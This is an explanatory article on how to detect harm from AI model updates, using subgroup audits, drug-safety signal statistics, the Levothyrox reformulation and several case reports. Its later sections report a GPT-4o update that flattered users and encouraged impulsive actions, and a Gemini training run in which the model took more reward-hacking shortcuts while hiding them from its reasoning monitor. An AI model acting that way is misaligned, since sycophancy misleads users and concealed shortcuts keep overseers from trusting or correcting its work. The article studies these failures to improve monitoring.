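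Hooker and colleagues also note that the models were right only about half the time on photographs where the majority label had changed. This is less informative than it sounds, because when two sets of models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. The ranking is still a practical way to narrow down thousands of cases, but a reviewer can recognise a group only if the case reveals it, as a photograph may reveal someone's age but a typed question usually doesn't.

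### Combinations of groups and small groups

An audit can also miss harm to people who belong to two groups at once. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe models that appear fair to each group separately but treat some combinations of groups very differently. Suppose the 200 failures in the smaller group of 2,000 people were distributed like this:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
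|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 500 (1%) | 95 of 500 (19%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Men | 95 of 500 (19%) | 5 of 500 (1%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both sexes | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

Separate audits by sex and by age would each find a 10% error rate in every group, even though older women and younger men have nineteen times the error rate of everyone else. The problem also occurs in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, a 2019 study found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each group but left substantial gaps between combinations of groups.

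Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups, and testing them all would produce many false alarms. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general solution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) offers a method with guaranteed results, but only for a restricted version of the problem.

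The connection to learning also suggests a practical approach, because ordinary machine learning often works well on problems that are hard in the worst case. After an update, a developer could train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict new failures from what is known about each user. If the tree predicts more new failures for older women, the developer can check the pattern on new requests from them. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that no group was harmed, because the search may have missed a group or lacked the information needed to define it.

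Some groups are also too small for any search to find. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 people use a screen reader, software that reads text aloud for blind people, and an update raises the assistant's failure rate for them from 5% to 25%. That adds about four failures, too few for the exact version of McNemar's test to reach significance even if no other outcomes changed. With requests from 500 screen-reader users, the same change would produce about 100 extra failures, which the test would easily detect. But the developer would collect those requests only if something had already suggested that these users were having trouble, and the first sign may well be a complaint from one of them.

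## Counting user reports with the methods of drug safety

To find out whether an update has changed what goes wrong, a developer can collect complaints from all users and look for a type of failure that users report unusually often with the new version. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. They gather spontaneous reports, in which patients, doctors and manufacturers describe harm they suspect a drug caused, and search them for signals.

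Such reports can reveal harms that trials miss. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants and leave out many patients with other illnesses. If a trial with 3,000 participants finds no cases of liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

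But the reports alone can't give the rate of side effects, because they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble or how many had trouble and didn't report it. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* (Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 78% to 99% of side effects in France went unreported between 1997 and 2002. At those rates, 40 reports could represent anywhere from about 180 to 4,000 cases.

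### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality measures get around the missing denominator by asking what share of a product's reports concern one type of event. To apply them to an AI system, treat the version as the drug and the type of failure as the event. Suppose users of an assistant have sent in 1,400 complaints, some of them about fabricated sources (citations of documents that don't exist):

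| | Fabricated sources | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Earlier versions | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (40 / 200) / (60 / 1,200) = 20% / 5% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (40 / 160) / (60 / 1,140) = 4.75

A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 58, so the new version easily qualifies. Both measures still compare parts of a whole, so they have the same weakness as any test on failures alone. The PRR also rises if an update only fixes the problems behind other complaints.

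The odds ratio has a useful property when people report some failures more readily than others. Take the earlier example, scaled up to a million requests. The old version produces 35,000 wrongful refusals and 15,000 fabricated answers, and the new version the reverse. Users notice every refusal but few fabrications, so suppose they report 2% of refusals and 0.2% of fabrications:

| | Refusals reported | Fabrications reported | All reports |
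|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 700 | 30 | 730 |
| New version | 300 | 70 | 370 |

Complaints have halved, so a developer who tracked only the number of complaints would think the update a success. The ROR is (70 / 300) / (30 / 700) = 5.4, the same value the developer would get by counting every failure. The reporting rates cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. They would also cancel if users of the new version were twice as likely to report everything. The PRR is 4.6, although the share of fabrications among failures grew only from 30% to 70%, a factor of 2.3.

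### Masking

Suppose the new version also has an irritating tone, and 400 people report it. The 40 reports of fabricated sources now make up only 6.7% of the 600 total. The PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.3 and the ROR from 4.75 to 1.4, both below the usual threshold of 2, even though the assistant fabricates as many sources as before. This is called masking, where one problem generates so many reports that it hides another.

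Karapetiantz and colleagues use the term for a distortion of the background share. If a scandal over fabricated sources in an earlier version had drawn 240 extra reports about them, the background share would be 300 of 1,440, or 21%, and the new version's 20% would look normal.

An analyst can avoid the first kind of masking by comparing fabricated sources with one other type of complaint, chosen in advance because the update should not affect it. If billing problems account for 80 reports on the new version and 570 on the earlier ones, the odds ratio is (40 / 80) / (60 / 570) = 4.75, regardless of how many people complain about the tone. To avoid the second kind, the analyst can leave out the version that caused the scandal.

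Developers also have a count of use, which drug regulators usually lack. If the new version has handled 10 million requests and the earlier ones 60 million, reports of fabricated sources have risen from 1 to 4 per million requests, and complaints about tone don't affect this rate. But the rate doubles if users become twice as likely to complain about everything, while the PRR and ROR stay the same. It makes sense to calculate the rate as well as these ratios and to investigate any disagreement between them.

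### Small counts and shrinkage

The ratios are unstable when there are few reports. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports of a rare failure by chance alone, a single report gives a ratio of 10. Someone who checks hundreds of failure types across dozens of versions will find many such ratios, most of them meaningless. Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling each estimate towards 1, strongly when there are few reports and hardly at all when there are many.

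The information component, which the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala developed, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

information component = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The expected count is what the new version would have if fabricated sources made up the same share of its reports as of all reports. Here that is 200 × 100 / 1,400 = 14.3. The table gives the ratios before taking the logarithm:

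| | Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report of a rare failure | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Fabricated sources | 40 | 14.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| The same, with 400 complaints about tone | 40 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Analysts usually look for a lower limit above 1, which corresponds to an information component above 0. The single report no longer stands out, but the 40 reports still do. Shrinkage does not correct for masking, as the last row shows.

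The empirical Bayes geometric mean is a shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports, with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the data. The analyst calculates the observed and expected counts for every pair of product and event, then fits a statistical model of how the true ratios vary across pairs. Typically, most are near 1 and a few are far above it. Combining this distribution with a pair's own count gives a range of plausible ratios for that pair, and the measure is their geometric mean.

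The number of drug-event pairs a method flags depends heavily on its settings. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) applied two methods to 10,044 reports from the Veneto region of Italy, covering 12 drugs and 175 types of event. The empirical Bayes method flagged 15 of the 2,100 possible pairs. A newer method, which also groups related events, flagged 245, including all 15. But the newer method used a looser criterion. Its estimate had to exceed 2 and be statistically significant, whereas the older method required the lower end of a 99% interval to exceed 2. Without knowing which drugs caused which events, we can't tell whether the other 230 pairs are real effects or false alarms.

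Shrinkage matters more for AI than for drugs because a developer may release a new version every few weeks, leaving few reports on each. But shrinkage also delays the detection of real problems, so a single credible report that an assistant told someone to take a lethal dose deserves immediate investigation, regardless of the shrunken ratio.

### What makes people report

Publicity is the hardest bias to correct because it can affect one failure in one version. Suppose that, without publicity, the new version would draw 10 reports of fabricated sources and 160 of other failures, for a PRR of 1.2. If a newspaper story about its fabricated sources makes users four times as likely to report them, the version draws 40 such reports out of 200, as in the example, and the PRR rises to 4.0. The reporting rates don't cancel because the story changed the rate for only one cell of the table. A partial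 remedy is to count only reports made before the story appeared.

Duplic
ates have a similar effect. If 26 of the 40 reports concern one fabricated court case that spread on social media, only 15 separate failures remain and the PRR drops to 1.7. Duplication is a serious problem in public collections of AI failures. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 565 media reports about self-driving vehicles, which described only 75 incidents. Duplicates can also arise within a single post. Karapetiantz and colleagues, who searched French health forums for side effects, counted a drug-symptom pair again each time it recurred in the same post.

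Reports also can't reveal a harm that its victims don't recognise. An applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects sees only the rejection, not how the system treated similar applicants. Someone who never checks a fabricated source has no reason to complain. The odds ratio can compensate for a low reporting rate, but not for a rate of zero, so paired tests and audits are needed to find these failures.

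### A new formula for Levothyrox

The closest parallel in drug safety to an AI update is a 2017 change to the thyroid drug Levothyrox in France. The drug supplies a hormone to people whose thyroid makes too little of it. At the request of ANSM, the French medicines agency, Merck kept the hormone the same but replaced the lactose in the tablets with mannitol and citric acid, so that the dose would stay more stable in storage. According to ANSM (2017), about 2.6 million people in France were taking the drug. The agency opened a safety investigation when the new tablets went on sale in March, and from August very large numbers of patients reported side effects through the health ministry's website.

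By April 2018, 31,411 patients, about 1.43% of those who switched, had reported problems, according to Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*. Karapetiantz and colleagues cite a review of 1,544 patient reports to the centre in Nice, of which 1,372 concerned Levothyrox. When one drug accounts for so many of the reports in a database, a common complaint about it, such as tiredness, would be hard to detect as a side effect of any other drug.

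The wave changed the number of reports more than their composition. ANSM (2018) found that patients described much the same effects as with the old formula, but reported them with a frequency the agency had not expected at all. A PRR comparing the two formulas would therefore have been close to 1 for most effects.

For example, in the forum study, Karapetiantz and colleagues found that the PRR for Levothyrox and tiredness was above 1 throughout the study period. That period began in January 2017, two months before the new tablets went on sale, so the signal can't have been specific to the new tablets. Tiredness is a symptom of thyroid disease, and the researchers pooled the old and new formulas under the name of the active ingredient. The raw number of posts linking the drug to side effects was more informative, and it rose sharply in August 2017.

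Publicity may explain some of that increase. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) found that the phrase "old formula" was 160 times as frequent on one French forum in August 2017 as in March. The paper presents its method as a way to predict side effects early, but the press had been covering the problem since July.

An unannounced change can suppress reports instead. When the makers of Eltroxin, another brand of the same hormone, changed its composition in Israel in 2011, doctors saw patients with symptoms of too much or too little hormone. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* explains that the doctors didn't connect the symptoms with the change because they didn't know about it. Similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had already led to hundreds of reports, but the Israeli health ministry had not received that information in time. Likewise, users who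 aren't told that an AI assistant has been updated may not connect new failures with the update.

### Equivalent on average

Merck had tested the new formula on 204 healthy volunteers, each of whom took both versions, and compared how much hormone reached the blood over 72 hours. For the new formula to pass, the ratio of the two averages, including its margin of error, had to lie between 0.90 and 1.11. The averages differed by less than 1%, and the formula passed.

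Concordet and colleagues argued that this was the wrong question for people already taking the drug. Only a narrow range of doses works for each patient, and an average can hide large rises in some people and large falls in others, much as an unchanged error rate can hide new and repaired failures. When they calculated the ratio separately for each volunteer, it was between 0.90 and 1.11 for only 67 of the 204 (33%).

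Munafo, Krebs-Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on "Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations"*, replied on behalf of Merck, their employer. They objected, as Nicolas (2019) did in a later letter, that regulators use the range for averages, not individuals. Their stronger argument was about measurement error. The volunteers had healthy thyroids, and their own hormone made up about two thirds of the total in their blood. Researchers subtract this baseline to isolate the drug's contribution, which magnifies any error in percentage terms. If the true total is 100 units, of which 67 are natural, measuring it as 103 makes the drug's share look like 36 instead of 33, so a 3% error in the total becomes a 9% error in the drug's share.

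Munafo and colleagues then simulated 10,000 people taking the same formula twice, with a typical laboratory error of 10% in each blood measurement and no other differences. They found 66% of the individual ratios outside the range, almost the same as the 67% in the real trial.

That makes the headline figure much weaker evidence, but it doesn't explain the whole result. Without the subtraction, 17% of the real volunteers were still outside the range, compared with about 5% in the simulation. The excess could come from real differences between the formulas in some people, or from ordinary day-to-day variation within a person. The trial can't separate these because nobody took the same formula twice, just as a single run of each AI version can't separate an update's effects from run-to-run variation.

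In *Authors' Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), Concordet and colleagues said they had offered the figure only as a "warning signal", and that a trial in which each person took each formula twice would resolve the question. They placed the burden of proof on Merck. In *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019), they told other critics that they had never claimed to explain the patients' symptoms.

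A separate study had the denominator that the reports lacked. *Conséquences du passage à la nouvelle formule du Lévothyrox en France* (Dray-Spira, Colas and colleagues, 2019) used national health insurance records of more than two million patients to compare people who took the new formula in 2017 with similar people who had taken the old one a year earlier. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, visits to doctors rose notably but serious health problems did not increase. ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019) likewise found no evidence of an increased risk of serious problems. The agency concluded that the results reflected some patients' difficulties in changing formula, rather than any toxicity of the new one.

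This study is better evidence about serious harm than any number of reports, but it doesn't show that the complaints were imaginary, because insurance records include hospital stays but not months of fatigue. Blood tests were also little help, since two thirds of the 1,745 patients whose results investigators had from before and after the switch had normal levels of the hormone that doctors use to check the dose. The investigators never found an explanation. They concluded in their third report, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, that even a very large number of reports could no longer suggest new hypotheses.

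### Stopping, restarting and rolling back

A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a symptom can stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away, which is called dechallenge. Giving the drug again to see whether the symptom returns is called rechallenge. Balendran and colleagues describe how assessors use such evidence to classify a suspected link, from "certain" and "probable" down to "unlikely" or impossible to assess.

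France ran something like a mass dechallenge when it made alternatives available, including imports of the old formula under the name Euthyrox. Reports fell steeply from October 2017, and ANSM thought the alternatives might partly explain the drop. But patients knew which tablets they were taking, and press interest may have faded at the same time. Demand for the old formula continued, however. When Merck extended the imports to 2025, a patients' association told Le Quotidien du Médecin that about 100,000 people still used it, and ANSM's *Médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2025) announced supplies until the end of 2028.

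The developer of an AI system can do the equivalent of dechallenge by rolling back to the old version, and of rechallenge by reinstating the new one. If reports of fabricated sources fall after the rollback and rise again after the reinstatement, the update is a likely cause, because a news story or a change in the case mix would have to come and go on the same schedule to produce this pattern.

Developers can run a much better test than doctors can by randomly assigning users to the old or new version without telling them which, so that publicity affects both groups equally. At the rates in the example, 5 million requests to each version would produce about 20 reports of fabricated sources for the new version and 5 for the old. If the versions were equally prone to this failure, a split at least that uneven would occur 0.4% of the time.

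A developer can also test a single report by running the same request several times on each version. This is a form of rechallenge that exposes no users to the failure. For dangerous failures it is the only acceptable form, because nobody should reinstate a harmful version to see whether people get hurt again. The test works only if the developer has saved the assistant's inputs, including the earlier conversation and any documents it retrieved.

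When an update changed several components, rolling them all back shows that the update was at fault but not which component. The Italian study of drug reports had a similar problem when a report named several drugs. It divided the report equally among them, so each of three drugs got a third, but this doesn't identify which drug was responsible. A developer can test components separately by restoring the old retriever while keeping the new model, then doing the opposite. Balendran and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, which engineers call an ablation study.

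A rollback also brings back every failure that the update fixed. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a proposal for a medical AI system, therefore recommends that developers write down rollback criteria before they deploy.

### Drug safety methods for AI

In 2021, Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed that hospitals monitor algorithms as regulators monitor drugs, and coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for this. Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific study and prevention of "adverse effects of algorithms in health care". In the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí argues that algorithms are in some ways harder to monitor than drugs, because their effects also depend on who uses them and how they fit into a hospital's work.

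Balendran and colleagues propose that anyone in contact with a medical AI system, including patients, should be able to report a problem. The report should record the version of the system, the hardware and software around it, any other systems that influenced the output, and the events that led up to the error. To assess causality, they propose reproducing the error and testing the components separately.

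Recording the version is the most important of these for detecting a shift after an update. The Levothyrox forum study shows what happens when reports leave it out. Users often don't know which version they have, and a developer may run several at once, so the software should attach the version to each report automatically.

Balendran and colleagues also call for a shared vocabulary, mostly for describing data and models. Counting failures by type would also need a standard dictionary of failures, like the MedDRA dictionary that drug regulators use to code side effects, so that "worn out" and "exhausted" can count as the same event. The dictionary would have to stay fixed across an update. Suppose that support staff filed half of all fabricated sources under "wrong answer" before the release and began using the correct category only with the new version. The earlier versions' true share would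 be 120 of 1,200, or 10%, and the apparent fourfold increase would actually be twofold.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied disproportionality analysis to AI incident reports by version. In the closest work, Abraham and colleagues tested how well media reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, track the failures of self-driving vehicles. California's records provide an unusually good comparison because companies testing such vehicles there must report every collision and the miles they drive.

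The two records matched poorly. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is to be expected, since newspapers cover deaths and dramatic failures while the state counts every scrape. Still, anyone relying on the database would have missed most of the turning points in the official record.

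Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, not rising danger, explains the number of incidents in the media. Incidents per million miles did fall while the raw count stayed flat, but chance could easily produce a fall of that size (p = 0.27). The database is also too sparse for the methods in this section. It contains 75 vehicle incidents from more than ten years, spread across several companies and many versions of their software. Developers of widely used assistants have far more complaints, and they know which version each user had and how many requests each version handled. They could do the first such analysis with records they already keep.

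## Case reports of updates to deployed assistants

The closest equivalent to a medical case report for AI updates is a detailed account of one change that went wrong, often a postmortem that the developer publishes after fixing the problem. Complaint statistics can suggest that an update did damage, but a good account can also explain how the damage happened and why the tests missed it.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

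*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI kept both versions available to programmers, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. In one test, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. The average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the steps and just answered "No". Over the same months, the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

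The paper spread quickly, since many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on such a test, and one that calls every number composite scores zero, though neither can tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that checking the last digit wouldn't help. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it listed the possible factors but rejected them all without doing the divisions.

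Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On all 1,000 numbers, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the versions did as well on the primes as before, their accuracy on the composites follows by subtraction:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites (calculated) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

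Most of the original collapse therefore came from a change in the default guess. Suppose a model pays no attention to the number and answers "prime" with probability *g*. Its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = (share of primes in the test × *g*) + (share of composites × (1 − *g*))

On a test of only primes, accuracy equals *g*, so a change in how often the model guesses "prime" looks like a change in ability. When half the numbers are prime, accuracy is 50% for any *g*.

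For the same reason, a new default guess can't explain the 33-point fall on the balanced test. The June version did about as well as guessing would, but the March version did much better. It seems to have recognised many of the composites in this test, although it failed on Narayanan and Kapoor's, perhaps because more of Chen and colleagues' numbers had small factors. Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the models were "equally awful" is therefore right for hard composites but overstated for the revised test.

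The June version had probably stopped working through the steps. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to count happy numbers, which eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of the squares of their digits. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without an instruction to reason in steps. With the instruction, it fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version usually answered that there was only one happy number.

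Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust afterwards. They think the paper showed only that behaviour had changed, but add that this distinction is little help to users whose prompts have stopped working.

An update to GPT-4 improved its code for people copying it out of a chat but broke it for programs that ran the whole reply. On 50 programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to wrap its code in marks that a chat window probably uses for formatting. When Chen and colleagues removed the text that wasn't code from both versions' replies, the pass rate was 52% before the update and 70% after it.

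But the update helped an agent built with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications. The agent needed replies in a fixed format that the March version often failed to follow. After the update, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-4 must have newly failed between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions, depending on how many of the changes corrected earlier errors. Some of these changes could be run-to-run variation. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 2.8% of its answers when the March version was rerun and 7.0% when the June version was rerun, compared with 27% between the two versions.

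These results are mixed and don't show a general decline. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in *Scientific American*'s *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. The team worked from outside OpenAI, so its results also can't show which internal checks the June version had passed.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

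In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

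The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

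Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

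A larger trial might not have helped. OpenAI judged trials partly by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added those same clicks to the signals that guided training, so the trial partly measured something that training had already pushed up. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge a model's answers, rather than improving the answers.

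Approval can rise because of a failure. Suppose 2% of conversations are about a risky personal decision, and approval in those goes from 60% to 90% because the new version endorses whatever the user proposes. If approval in all other conversations stays at 80%, the overall rate rises from 79.6% to 80.2%. The harmful change would make the update look better, and including more users in the trial would make the gain more statistically certain.

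How much harm sycophancy does also depends on the mix of conversations in which it occurs. Flattery about a plan to stop medical treatment could do far more harm than flattery about a poem. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. The first account put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Neither account estimates how many conversations the update affected, or how many of those involved someone in a vulnerable position.

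OpenAI's update combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, better use of a user's stored memories and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It didn't report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which would have tested this explanation.

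In response, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected little change.

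### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that its work had deteriorated, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default setting |
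| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People using the new system prompt |

Two of the changes overlapped for 12 days, and for about six days in April none was in effect. Each change caused a different kind of failure in a different part of usage, so together the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first.

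The first change lowered the default reasoning setting from "high" to "medium" because, at "high", the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic accepted the trade-off after finding in tests that "medium" was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it explained the new default in a message in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it alone, and the company eventually restored the old default. In this case, Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would drop, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

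The second change contained a bug. The agent normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can see why it made its earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, but the program deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. As the agent lost more of this record, it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing earlier computation. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast, a complaint that seemed unrelated to the agent's forgetfulness.

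The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most text-terminal sessions, even in the public version of the program. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The idle sessions that Anthropic describes as a "corner case" are common for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. The bug would have affected most of the work of someone with this habit. A test that gives the agent a fresh task and lets it run to the end would never trigger the bug.

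The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction.

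That figure is hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't name the test, give its size or say how much the score varies between reruns. If the drop was three percentage points and churn was 10%, the power formula from Kübler and colleagues implies that reliable detection would take about 870 tasks. Anthropic also ran several tests and reported the one that showed a drop, which makes a chance result more likely. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

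Some independent evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*. She found that the agent had shifted towards editing code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes that Anthropic identified, although its postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. Users can apply the same method to their own logs without reference answers.

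The article's other evidence is weaker. One user reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the improvement that followed as confirmation that the limits had done harm, but a single user who expected an improvement and had no comparison can't establish that.

Anthropic plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version customers have. Changes that might reduce quality will get a longer trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual rollout. Anthropic will also give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug with that context, while Opus 4.6 did not.

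### A training run that hid its shortcuts

Users could see the failures in Claude Code, but an example from Google shows how a change can increase the number of failures while making them harder to see. The example involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning to catch shortcuts.

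In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

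Taking the signs in the solutions as a measure of how many shortcuts there were, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have recorded a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious wording would have recorded a 61% improvement. The figures differ because the second measures how often certain terms appear, and the reasoning behind a single shortcut may contain one such term or many.

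A penalty can have this effect because the grader sees the reasoning. If two solutions use the same shortcut and only one includes an admission, the grader is more likely to penalize that one. Training then makes admissions rarer, whether or not shortcuts also become rarer. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation.

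Google detected the shift by examining the solutions separately from the reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released product, so it affected no users. It is good evidence that failures can shift in this way to where a monitor doesn't detect them, but one run and one comparison can't show how often that happens in ordinary updates.

### Missing counts and missing cases

Because developers write most of these accounts, outsiders can seldom check them. The GPT-4 study is the exception because Chen and colleagues released their questions and the models' answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor find the flaw in the original results. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 3% drop in this way. Developers also have an interest in how they describe their motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and used faster responses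 as an excuse. Anthropic's own account mentions both speed and lower costs for users, but an outsider can't determine how much each mattered.

Developers could at least publish how many people an update affected, and they sometimes publish part of this information. In 2025 Anthropic traced an earlier set of complaints to three infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), one of them sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The share of people affected depends on how the errors were spread among them. If the errors fell at random and each person sent ten requests in that hour, about 83% of people would have had at least one go wrong. If the same people's requests went to the wrong servers every time, only 16% of people would have been affected, but they would have had no working answers. Neither figure would measure how much harm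 the errors did.

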